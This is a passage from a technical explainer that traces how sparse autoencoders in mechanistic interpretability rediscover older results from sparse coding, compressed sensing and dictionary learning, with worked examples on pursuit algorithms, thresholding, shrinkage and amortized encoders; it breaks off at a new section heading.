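# Rediscovered signal processing and matrix factorization results in mechanistic interpretability

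## One factorization problem and two research communities

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations, not just its inputs and outputs. Since 2022, much of the field has relied on one procedure, which rewrites each vector of numbers that a network computes internally as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Neuroscientists, statisticians and signal-processing engineers have worked on the same procedure since the 1990s, under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning. They built algorithms for it, proved theorems about when it succeeds, and documented several ways it fails. Interpretability researchers cited part of that work, gave new names to other parts, and may have rediscovered some of it independently.

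### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In many layers, each coordinate of the activation is the output of one artificial neuron. Interpreting activations one neuron at a time is often difficult because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

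One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. (A feature here is some property of the input, such as "this text is in Korean".) Overlap is unavoidable because a space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. When one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too, which is called interference. If features are rare, they are seldom active together, and interference does little harm.

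*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in very small networks. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the researchers made the features sparse, the network began to store the extra ones in overlapping directions.

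Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own, and that dictionary learning can find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

### The model x ≈ Dz

If features are directions and only a few are active at once, an activation x is approximately Dz, where the columns of the matrix D are the feature directions and z lists their strengths, which are mostly zero. D is called the dictionary, its columns are called atoms, and z is called the sparse code. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than x has dimensions.

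*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions, and it is easy to put numbers on that picture. Place the three atoms 120 degrees apart:

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the activation is x = (−1, 1.73). This is green at strength 2, so one code for it is (0, 2, 0). But the three atoms sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves x unchanged. The codes (1, 3, 1) and (−2, 0, −2) give the same activation, as do infinitely many others, because there are only two equations for the three unknown strengths. Requiring the sparsest code selects (0, 2, 0), the only one of these codes with a single nonzero entry.

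A network could read the colours back by taking the dot product of x with each atom, which gives −1, 2 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero, leaving exactly (0, 2, 0).

If red and green are both active at strength 1, then x = (0.5, 0.87). The dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the ReLU returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right colours at half their true strength. A worse problem is that x also equals blue at strength −1, which is a sparser code than the true one. The sparsest code is therefore wrong unless negative strengths are ruled out. Even with three atoms in a plane, whether the sparsest code is the true code depends on how many features are active, how much the atoms overlap, and what else we assume.

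In this example D was known, and recovering a sparse z from x in that case is the subject of compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. Interpretability researchers don't know D, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives this as the reason to turn from compressed sensing to sparse coding, where both the atoms and the codes must be learned from the data. This harder problem is also called dictionary learning.

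### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that does dictionary learning by gradient descent. Its encoder computes a code from the activation, z = ReLU(Wx + b), and its decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + c, where W, D, b and c are all learned. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

over a large collection of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for the total strength in the code and pushes most entries to zero, with λ setting the price. One would rather charge for the number of nonzero entries, but, as Barez and colleagues explain, that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere and so gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The usual recipe also fixes every atom at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve all the strengths, double the length of all the atoms, and pay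 a smaller penalty for a code that is no sparser.

Scale sets these dictionaries apart from most older ones. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million atoms on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

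A low loss means that a sparse factorization fits the activations, but it is much weaker evidence that the network computes with those particular atoms. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, warn that an SAE may pick up the structure of the dataset more than the structure of the network's computation. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested a version of this worry. They trained SAEs on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had a language model explain a sample of the atoms, and scored each explanation by how well it predicted when its atom was active. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones.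 However, the scores did not reflect a difference in what the atoms represented: atoms from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while those from trained networks grew more abstract in later layers.

Any dictionary that yields short, accurate codes is good enough for compressing images. Interpretability researchers usually use the same equation to look for the true dictionary, if there is one, which is a much more demanding task.

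### One product, many constraints

If n activations are the columns of a matrix X and their codes are the columns of Z, the model becomes a matrix factorization, X ≈ DZ. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) writes k-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA), nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) and SAEs as minimizing the same squared error, ‖X − DZ‖², under different constraints. The table adds K-SVD, a dictionary learning algorithm from 2006, and independent component analysis (ICA), which fits the same product with a different objective.

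| Method | Constraint on the atoms (D) | Constraint on the codes (Z) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | None; each atom is a cluster centre | One entry per data point equals 1, the rest are 0 | Squared error |
| PCA | Perpendicular, length 1 | None | Squared error |
| NMF | No negative entries | No negative entries | Squared error |
| ICA | As many atoms as dimensions (classical version) | None | Statistical independence of the rows of Z |
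| K-SVD | Length 1; may be overcomplete | At most k nonzero entries per data point | Squared error |
| SAE | Length 1; usually overcomplete | Output of a one-layer encoder, with no negative and few nonzero entries | Squared error plus a sparsity penalty |

Several of these constraints determine whether a method can handle superposition. PCA cannot, because its atoms must be perpendicular, which limits it to d atoms. Classical ICA is also limited to d atoms, and it assumes that the features are statistically independent, which Barez and colleagues doubt for neural networks. NMF requires data without negative entries, but activations often have them, so researchers tend to use semi-NMF, a relaxed version that requires only the codes to be nonnegative and allows negative numbers in the atoms.

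K-SVD and SAEs are the closest pair in the table. Both find a sparse code over an overcomplete dictionary, but K-SVD searches for a good code separately for each data point, while an SAE computes every code with the same learned formula. This gives SAEs a practical advantage. They can be trained on small batches of data with backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, while Fel and colleagues note that the usual solvers for k-means, PCA and NMF do not run this way. In their comparison on four large vision models, SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than two variants of NMF at the same sparsity.

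### How the two lines of work developed

Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, took a redundant dictionary of waveforms as given and asked how to write a signal as a combination of a few of them. Their algorithm picks the waveform that best matches the signal, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left.

Three years later, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field learned the dictionary itself by training a model to represent natural images with sparse codes. The atoms it learned were localized, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. (A cell's receptive field is the pattern of light it responds to.) *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) then examined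 codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions.

Aharon and colleagues published K-SVD, which alternates between finding codes for fixed atoms and updating the atoms, in 2006. Donoho, and separately Candès and colleagues, published founding papers of compressed sensing in the same year. Heap and colleagues trace the sparse autoencoder to work from 2006, 2011 and 2014, well before anyone applied it to a large language model.

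The second line grew out of the study of language. Arora and colleagues (2018) proposed that when a word has several meanings, its embedding (the vector a model assigns to it) is a sum of vectors for the separate meanings. They used sparse coding to find those vectors. Elhage and colleagues name this as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. Other groups factored word embeddings in similar ways, and Subramanian and colleagues already used a sparse autoencoder. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, though Bricken and colleagues describe them as looking for fewer atoms than dimensions.

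*Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022) listed dictionary learning as a possible way to undo superposition. Later that year, Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried it with an SAE. They generated artificial activations from a known dictionary with twice as many atoms as dimensions, and the SAE recovered that dictionary almost completely. This held across a nearly tenfold range of λ and for learned dictionaries from one to eight times the true size. The results on a small language model looked different enough from those on the artificial data that the group called for more experiments before drawing conclusions. Cunningham and colleagues built on this work in a series of interim reports in 2023, in parallel with Bricken and colleagues. Bricken's group credits Sharkey's with singling out the sparse autoencoder while Bricken's was still pursuing several approaches.

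The two lines of research were never isolated from each other. The methods used to factor word embeddings came directly from sparse coding, and the 2022 papers cite Olshausen and Field.

### Four relations between an old result and a new one

A newer result can relate to an older one in at least four ways. One paper may contain several of these relationships, so the labels apply to individual claims rather than whole papers.

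*Acknowledged borrowing* is the simplest case. Researchers take an idea from an older source and say so where they use it, either with a citation or in a plain statement. Bricken and colleagues do this when they call their decomposition "just a linear matrix factorization of the kind commonly employed in dictionary learning". A mention in a long list of related work is weaker evidence of borrowing, because it suggests only that the researchers knew of a paper, not that they used any result in it.

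The label *an old idea under a new name* requires a term-by-term match under which the two definitions coincide. It doesn't matter what the newer authors knew. Heap and colleagues apply this label to superposition itself, which they describe as a founding observation of computational neuroscience under another name. The match is good but not perfect. In Olshausen and Field's work, the image is x and the neurons are the code z. In interpretability, the neurons are x, and the code is what researchers hope to recover from them, a reversal that Elhage and colleagues point out themselves. The label therefore fits the mathematics of overcomplete codes but not the claim that trained networks store their features this way, which no study of images could have settled.

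*Independent rediscovery* is the hardest label to support because it requires showing both that an older source contains the result, under assumptions that cover the new case, and that the newer authors reached it without using that source. Dated drafts, the newer authors' account of how they worked, or their surprise at something a theorem already implied can help to establish the second point.

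The Conjecture post shows some of that surprise. It reports that neither the group nor a couple of other researchers they spoke to had found it obvious that an SAE would recover the true atoms. But the post also cites a textbook proof that L1 minimization can recover such features, and an independent 2022 result on autoencoders with sparse and nonnegative codes. Most likely, the group ran the experiment on intuition and found the theory before publishing, which would make this less than a full rediscovery.

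When a missing citation is the only evidence, the only safe conclusion is that the older work went uncited. Authors sometimes leave out work they know because they regard it as common knowledge or because another paper already covers it. Bricken and colleagues, for example, decline to review the links to compressed sensing and sparse coding and refer readers to the related-work section of *Toy Models of Superposition*, so their own reference list understates what they knew. Authors can also suspect that earlier work exists without knowing of any. In *Distributed Representations* (2023), an informal note that separates two senses of that term in neuroscience, Olah disclaims any novelty, says it is very possible that others had made the distinction before, and asks readers to send references.

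A result counts as *a new result on ground the old theory did not cover* only if we can name an assumption of the older theory that fails in the new setting. This label is always somewhat provisional, since the result may already exist in older work that no one has checked. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) is a good test case because compressed sensing theory already implies a limit on superposition. To recover n features of which k are active at a time, a layer needs at least on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions, which is roughly 460, up to a constant factor, for 10,000 features with 100 active at once. But the paper also lists ways in which its networks depart from the standard setting. They learn the matrix that compresses the features, whereas compressed sensing theory starts from a matrix with suitable properties. They must also recover the features with a single linear map and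 a ReLU, whereas a compressed sensing algorithm can use any computation. The old bound limits how many features a layer can hold, but it does not predict whether gradient descent will produce overlapping features or at what level of sparsity the overlap begins. The paper's experiments determined both for the small networks it studied.

Computation is even further from the older theory, which is about storing and recovering a sparse vector. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats sparse coding and compressed sensing as studies of the same question as superposition, and also reports a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute with their features. For certain families of sparse yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

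## Computing a sparse code: pursuit, thresholding and the SAE encoder

Suppose we already know the dictionary D and need only the sparse code z of an activation x. This is easier than dictionary learning, but it is still NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The hard part is choosing which atoms are active. Once they are chosen, ordinary least squares gives their strengths, but there are about 10⁶⁶ ways to choose 20 atoms from a dictionary of 16,384. Signal processing researchers therefore use approximate methods, and the encoder of an SAE is the first step of one of them.

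The methods differ most when atoms overlap, and three atoms are enough to show how:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- d₃ = (0, 0, 1)

Each atom has length 1. The cosine between d₁ and d₂ is 0.8, and d₃ is perpendicular to both. Let x = 4d₁ + d₃, so that the true code is (4, 0, 1). (The coordinates of x are also (4, 0, 1), because d₁ and d₃ lie along the axes.)

### Greedy pursuit

Matching pursuit, Mallat and Zhang's 1993 algorithm, builds the code one atom at a time. It starts with z = 0 and a residual r = x, and repeats three steps:

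1. Compute the inner product of r with every atom, and pick the atom dⱼ with the largest one.
2. Add that inner product to zⱼ.
3. Subtract the same multiple of dⱼ from r.

(The original version compares absolute values, which allows negative strengths.)

In the example, the inner products are 4, 3.2 and 1, so the algorithm picks d₁ with strength 4. That leaves r = (0, 0, 1), whose inner products with the atoms are 0, 0 and 1. The second round picks d₃ with strength 1, which leaves r at zero, and the code is exactly right. The 3.2 came entirely from the overlap between d₂ and d₁, so subtracting d₁'s contribution removed it.

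*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) restates the guarantees from the 1993 paper. The reconstruction error never rises from one round to the next, and it converges to the lowest value that the atoms allow. Convergence can be slow, because each round makes r perpendicular only to the atom it has just used. If x = 2d₁ + d₂, the first two rounds give strengths of 2.8 and 0.36. The algorithm then has to return to d₁ to remove the excess, and it approaches the true strengths of 2 and 1 only gradually. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), also from 1993, recomputes the strengths of all the chosen atoms by least squares after each pick, so it finds the correct strengths in this example after two picks.

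Pursuit can take much more computation than a single pass through an encoder, because every round compares the residual with the whole dictionary. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a version of K-SVD for transformer activations, avoids most of this work by computing DᵀD, the matrix of inner products between atoms, once for the whole dataset. After each pick, it updates the residual's inner products with the atoms by subtracting a multiple of one column of that matrix. In the example, the update is (4, 3.2, 1) − 4 × (1, 0.8, 0) = (0, 0, 1). Encoding one activation typically takes less than a millisecond, even with a large dictionary. The paper cites Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda (1997) for similar shortcuts.

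### One step of soft thresholding is an SAE encoder

The lasso, which Tibshirani introduced to statistics in 1996, replaces the search over sets of atoms with a penalty on total strength. With nonnegative codes, the problem is to minimize

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ zᵢ, subject to z ≥ 0.

Apart from the factor of ½, which only rescales λ, this is the SAE training loss from the previous section, with D fixed and z chosen freely for each activation. Unlike the search over sets, this problem is convex, so a descent algorithm will reach the minimum.

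A standard algorithm for it is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. The slope of the first term is −Dᵀ(x − Dz), so ISTA moves z by a step of size η in the opposite direction. It then lowers every entry by ηλ to account for the penalty, and sets any negative entry to zero:

z ← ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) − ηλ)

Lowering a value by a constant and cutting it off at zero is soft thresholding. If we start from z = 0, the term Dz vanishes and the first step gives

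z = ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ) = η ReLU(Dᵀx − λ).

With η = 1, this is ReLU(Dᵀx − λ). A smaller η scales all the strengths down but leaves the same atoms active. An SAE encoder computes ReLU(Wx + b), which matches the η = 1 formula when W = Dᵀ and every entry of b is −λ. Training can move W away from Dᵀ and give each atom its own bias, but the encoder keeps this form. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set W to Dᵀ at the start of training because it reduced the number of atoms that never activate.

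If the atoms are perpendicular, one step with η = 1 solves the lasso exactly. Otherwise, Dᵀx counts the overlap between atoms more than once, and later ISTA steps correct this by subtracting DᵀDz. In the example with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the first step gives (1.95, 1.55, 0.45), in which the wrong atom d₂ is almost as strong as d₁. The strength of d₂ first reaches zero at step 35, and the code settles at (3.9, 0, 0.9). An SAE stops after the first step, before any correction.

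FISTA, a 2009 refinement by Beck and Teboulle, reaches the same solution in fewer steps, and several of the experiments below use it.

### Shrinkage and hard thresholding

The lasso found the right atoms in the example, but both strengths are 0.1 too low. For any λ below 1, the solution is (4 − λ, 0, 1 − λ). At λ = 0.5, d₁ loses an eighth of its strength and d₃ loses half. This bias, called shrinkage, also occurs in SAEs. An SAE encoder can learn any scale, but the training loss penalizes strength, so the loss is lower for codes that are slightly too weak.

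Statisticians have known about shrinkage since Tibshirani's 1996 paper. Their remedy was to use the penalty to choose the atoms, then estimate the strengths again with a weaker penalty or none, as in Meinshausen's relaxed lasso (2007). Here, a least-squares fit of d₁ and d₃ to x restores (4, 0, 1).

In early 2024, Wright and Sharkey reported the same bias in SAEs under the name feature suppression, and proposed correcting it by fine-tuning a scale for each atom. Three other remedies followed within months:

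- *Gated SAEs* (Rajamanoharan and colleagues, April 2024) decide which atoms are active separately from how strong they are. This resembles the relaxed lasso, except that a single encoder learns both parts.
- *TopK SAEs* (Gao and colleagues, June 2024) keep the k largest entries of the code, set the rest to zero, and drop the L1 penalty altogether.
- *JumpReLU SAEs* (Rajamanoharan and colleagues, July 2024) keep every entry above a learned threshold at its full value and set the rest to zero.

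TopK and JumpReLU are forms of hard thresholding, which leaves the surviving values unchanged, whereas soft thresholding lowers them all. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) compares the TopK encoder to a learned hard-thresholding step.

Gao and colleagues cite Tibshirani for shrinkage and Makhzani and Frey (2013) for the TopK autoencoder. They trace the JumpReLU function to a 2014 autoencoder paper and to a 2019 paper that named it and used it to defend networks against adversarial attacks. To measure shrinkage, they kept each SAE's choice of active atoms and re-optimized only the strengths, a procedure they credit to K-SVD, the relaxed lasso and a 2009 thresholding paper. The strengths rose on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, as we would expect if the L1 penalty had pushed down the ReLU strengths. Re-optimizing closed only part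 of the gap in reconstruction error between the two, so shrinkage does not fully explain why TopK does better.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) also compares feature suppression to Tibshirani's shrinkage. The two are similar enough to call feature suppression an old idea under a new name. Whether it was also a rediscovery depends on how Wright and Sharkey arrived at it, and the new name alone doesn't show that.

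### What one pass misses

Hard thresholding corrects the strengths but not the choice of atoms. With W = Dᵀ, the inner products are 4, 3.2 and 1, so a TopK encoder that keeps two entries picks d₁ and d₂. Re-estimating the strengths does not help, since the best fit with d₁ and d₂ gives d₂ a strength of zero and still leaves out d₃.

| SAE encoder | Classical counterpart | Code for x = 4d₁ + d₃, with W = Dᵀ |
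|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias −0.1 | One soft-thresholding step | (3.9, 3.1, 0.9) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | One hard-thresholding step | (4, 3.2, 1) |
| TopK, k = 2 | One hard-thresholding step that keeps two entries | (4, 3.2, 0) |
| Matching pursuit, two rounds | Matching pursuit | (4, 0, 1) |

No common threshold could separate the right atoms from the wrong one, because d₂ scores higher than d₃. A separate threshold for each atom could exclude d₂ in this case, but the threshold for d₂ would have to be at least 3.2. The encoder would then miss d₂ if it were the only active atom, with a strength of 3.

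An SAE can also avoid this problem by learning a W different from Dᵀ. These three atoms are linearly independent, so D has an inverse. The first row of D⁻¹ is (1, −1.33, 0), which has inner product 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂ and d₃. With W = D⁻¹, the encoder recovers the strengths of all three atoms exactly, however much the atoms overlap.

This no longer works when D is overcomplete. O'Neill and colleagues proved that no encoder with one linear map and a ReLU can then recover every sparse code, even if each code has at most two active atoms. Their argument for nonnegative codes uses the matrix G = WD, whose entry Gᵢⱼ is the amount that one unit of atom j adds to entry i of the code before the ReLU.

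1. When only atom j is active, with strength 1, entry j must equal 1 and the ReLU must set all the other entries to zero. So Gⱼⱼ = 1, and Gᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every other i.
2. When atoms i and j are both active with strength 1, entry i must again equal 1. Before the ReLU it is Gᵢᵢ + Gᵢⱼ = 1 + Gᵢⱼ, so Gᵢⱼ = 0.
3. Applying this to every pair makes G the identity matrix, which has rank m, the number of atoms. But W acts on activations with only d dimensions, so the rank of G is at most d, which is less than m.

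The red, green and blue atoms of the previous section are a small example of the theorem. The encoder with W = Dᵀ recovered each colour perfectly on its own, but when red and green were present together, it returned each at half strength. By the theorem, no other W could fix this without introducing another error.

The theorem is about exact recovery of every possible code. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with results from 2018 and 2019, which show that a one-pass encoder can recover most codes if the codes come from a suitable random distribution and the encoder's weights start close enough to the true dictionary. These results are compatible with the theorem, which rules out a perfect encoder but doesn't estimate how often or how badly a trained SAE goes wrong on typical activations. The theorem also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or steps, which can correct an earlier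 estimate.

### How many active atoms the theory guarantees

For pursuit and the lasso, the older theory gives a guarantee in terms of coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, written μ. If the number of active atoms k satisfies

k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

then the sparse code is unique, and OMP and L1 minimization both recover it in the absence of noise. Valentin and colleagues bring this condition to transformer activations, citing Tropp and Gilbert (2007). They combine it with the Welch bound of 1974, which limits how far apart m atoms can be in d dimensions:

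μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, has activations of 2,304 dimensions. For a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, the Welch bound gives a μ of at least 0.019. Even at that value, the guarantee would cover at most 26 active atoms. Coherence depends on the most similar pair of atoms, so a single pair can greatly weaken the guarantee. At μ = 0.56, or any μ of 1/3 or more, it covers only one active atom. Real dictionaries can have much higher coherence than that. In the dictionaries that Valentin and colleagues learned for Gemma-2-2B with their version of K-SVD, a noticeable number of atoms were almost parallel to another atom.

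One thresholding pass needs a stronger condition. Suppose the active strengths lie between a and A. In the worst case, overlap lowers the inner product for the weakest active atom to a − μ(k − 1)A and raises that of an inactive atom to μkA. The right atoms are sure to score highest only if the first number exceeds the second, which means

k < ½(1 + a/(μA)).

If the strongest atom is ten times as strong as the weakest, the thresholding guarantee covers only 3 active atoms even at μ = 0.019, while the pursuit guarantee covers 26. Pursuit does better because it removes the strong atoms before it looks for the weak ones.

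Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in practice very pessimistic. The three-atom example has μ = 0.8, so the guarantee covers one active atom, yet matching pursuit recovered two. Coherence depends only on the most similar pair of atoms, so one such pair lowers the guaranteed k for every code, including codes that use neither atom. Costa and colleagues cite a 2007 result that matching pursuit can work with a highly coherent dictionary if the overlaps stay within small groups of atoms. A low guaranteed k therefore isn't evidence that a dictionary's codes are wrong.

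Compressed sensing gives much better guarantees for random dictionaries, and these also favour methods that do more than read each feature linearly. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a case with a million features, 100 of them active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method such as the lasso needs about 920 dimensions to recover the code. Reading each feature with a linear map needs about 20,000, even with some error allowed, according to a 2026 result of Garg and colleagues. Many language models have activations with a few thousand dimensions, between these two figures.

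### Learned encoders and the amortization gap

Replacing a slow search with a trained network is also an older idea. Gregor and LeCun (2010) took a fixed number of ISTA steps, treated each one as a layer of a neural network, and learned the matrices and thresholds from data. Their method, LISTA, repeats the update

z ← ReLU(Ax + Bz − θ),

here written for nonnegative codes. ISTA is the special case with A = ηDᵀ, B = I − ηDᵀD and θ = ηλ. Starting from z = 0, a single layer of LISTA is ReLU(Ax − θ), which is again an SAE encoder.

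LISTA and the SAE encoder differ mainly in how they are trained. LISTA takes the dictionary as given and learns to approximate its lasso codes. An SAE learns the dictionary and encoder together from reconstruction error, and training never compares the encoder's codes with better ones. *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (2021), from outside interpretability, describes an intermediate design, an encoder trained alongside the decoder to predict the codes that FISTA finds. FISTA can then start from the encoder's predictions.

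Statisticians call this shortcut amortized inference because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over all the inputs it later handles. The amortization gap is how much worse the encoder's codes are than those found by solving for each input separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as amortized sparse coding, with a gap of zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every input.

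O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. They scored each method by mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true feature with a learned one and averages the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder. Optimizing each code separately, starting from the SAE's code, scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than the other methods. A larger test, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, compared only the SAE encoder and encoders with a hidden layer, and the gap between them was slightly wider.

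Real activations gave a less tidy result. The same group trained three kinds of encoder on activations from GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 atoms:

| Encoder | Normalized reconstruction error | Active atoms per token | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | about 0.6 |

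The interpretability score, like Heap and colleagues', tests explanations written by a language model. Iterative sparse coding used about half as many atoms as the SAE, which may account for its higher error, but its atoms were no easier to explain. O'Neill and colleagues think they probably tuned it poorly. The encoder with a hidden layer did much better, though they leave open why. This result counts against the common worry that more powerful encoders will find less interpretable features, but it comes from only one layer of one small model.

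### Matching pursuit inside an SAE

In 2025, Costa and colleagues built matching pursuit into an SAE. Their MP-SAE encodes by running a fixed number of matching pursuit rounds with the current dictionary, so it has no encoder matrix. Training adjusts the dictionary by backpropagation through all the rounds. They acknowledge the borrowing and restate proofs from Mallat and Zhang.

Their first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed the images better than four one-pass SAEs at every sparsity level, with half as many parameters. It typically began with an atom shaped like a whole digit and then added pen strokes. Its dictionary was more coherent than those of the one-pass SAEs, but the atoms it combined for any one image overlapped less. Costa and colleagues take this as a sign that one-pass encoders push SAEs towards dictionaries of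 nearly perpendicular atoms, whether or not the true features are.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), by the same group, tests this on 20 artificial features: 11 top-level features, three of which had three children each. Parents were perpendicular to their children, while features on the same level could overlap. Two one-pass SAEs merged children with their parents. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested groups of atoms to encourage a hierarchy, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. Only MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure, and only when the overlap within levels was low to moderate.

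On activations from four large vision models, MP-SAE also explained more of the variance than the one-pass SAEs at the same sparsity. Its error kept falling when it ran for more rounds than in training, whereas TopK SAEs often got worse when k was raised above its training value. Gao and colleagues had already reported this weakness and reduced it by training with several values of k at once. The MP-SAE researchers do not present their method as a better architecture in general. They warn that a greedy method may be brittle under heavy noise, and that assuming a hierarchy may not suit every kind of data.

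This may not hold up well at scale. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known features and trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on them. The features were correlated and hierarchical, with 34 active on average. MP-SAE had the lowest reconstruction error but was poor at recovering the true features. The Matryoshka SAE recovered them best, despite its poor reconstruction.

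To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. The other SAEs then explained less of the variance, but MP-SAE explained more, even as its recovery of the features got worse. This is probably because, when many atoms share few dimensions, some atom nearly always points roughly along the residual, and a greedy search can use it to reduce the error whether or not it belongs in the code. The setup may have made this worse, because the SAEs had only a quarter as many atoms as there were features, so every residual could contain features with no atom of their own. But SAEs trained on language models probably also have fewer atoms than there are features, and Chanin had found in 2025 that MP-SAEs trained on language models also reconstructed well and scored poorly on interpretability benchmarks.

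*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (September 2026) replaces the greedy search with repeated hard thresholding. It adds these steps to a TopK SAE, as LISTA does for soft thresholding, and ties the extra matrices to the decoder. This is meant to make the encoder less dependent on knowing the number of active features in advance, whereas matching pursuit ideally needs one round for each active feature.

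### Better codes from the wrong atoms

If one-pass encoding were the main weakness of SAEs, keeping a trained SAE's dictionary and computing the codes with a better method would help. Doing so does improve reconstruction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for dictionaries of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, OMP lowered the error by 15 to 25% compared with the trained encoder in every setting tried. OMP also performed better than two other iterative methods from compressed sensing, one of them based on hard thresholding, perhaps because real activations are not exactly sparse combinations of the learned atoms.

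Recovering the true features depends on having an accurate dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data that left out certain combinations of features, then tested them on those combinations. When FISTA used the true dictionary, a simple classifier trained on its codes predicted a property of one feature with about 97% accuracy in this test, for up to 10,000 features. When FISTA used an SAE's dictionary instead, its codes were hardly better than those from the SAE's own encoder, because many of the SAE's atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, which no method of choosing strengths can correct.

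This fits the earlier results. O'Neill and colleagues found a clear benefit from better inference when they supplied the true dictionary. With the wrong atoms, better inference still lowers the reconstruction error, which it optimizes, but it does so by finding better combinations of the wrong atoms. The October 2026 overview in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* takes a similar view, that the learned directions limit what better inference can do when the dictionary is fixed. But it also mentions work by Sun and colleagues (2026) in which iterative encoders made atoms more selective for particular concepts, so better inference may have some benefit beyond reconstruction.

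Barin-Pacela and colleagues had more success using FISTA to compute codes while learning the dictionary, at least on small problems. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, this classical method recovered the features almost perfectly from 1,000 samples (an MCC of about 0.98), and SAEs did not match it even with more data. On eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-2B, classifiers trained on its codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. Most of the gain over the SAE was therefore accuracy that the SAE had lost relative to the raw activations. With 5,000 artificial features, the classical method failed too, with a cosine of only about 0.25 between its atoms and the true ones.

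## When the true dictionary can be recovered

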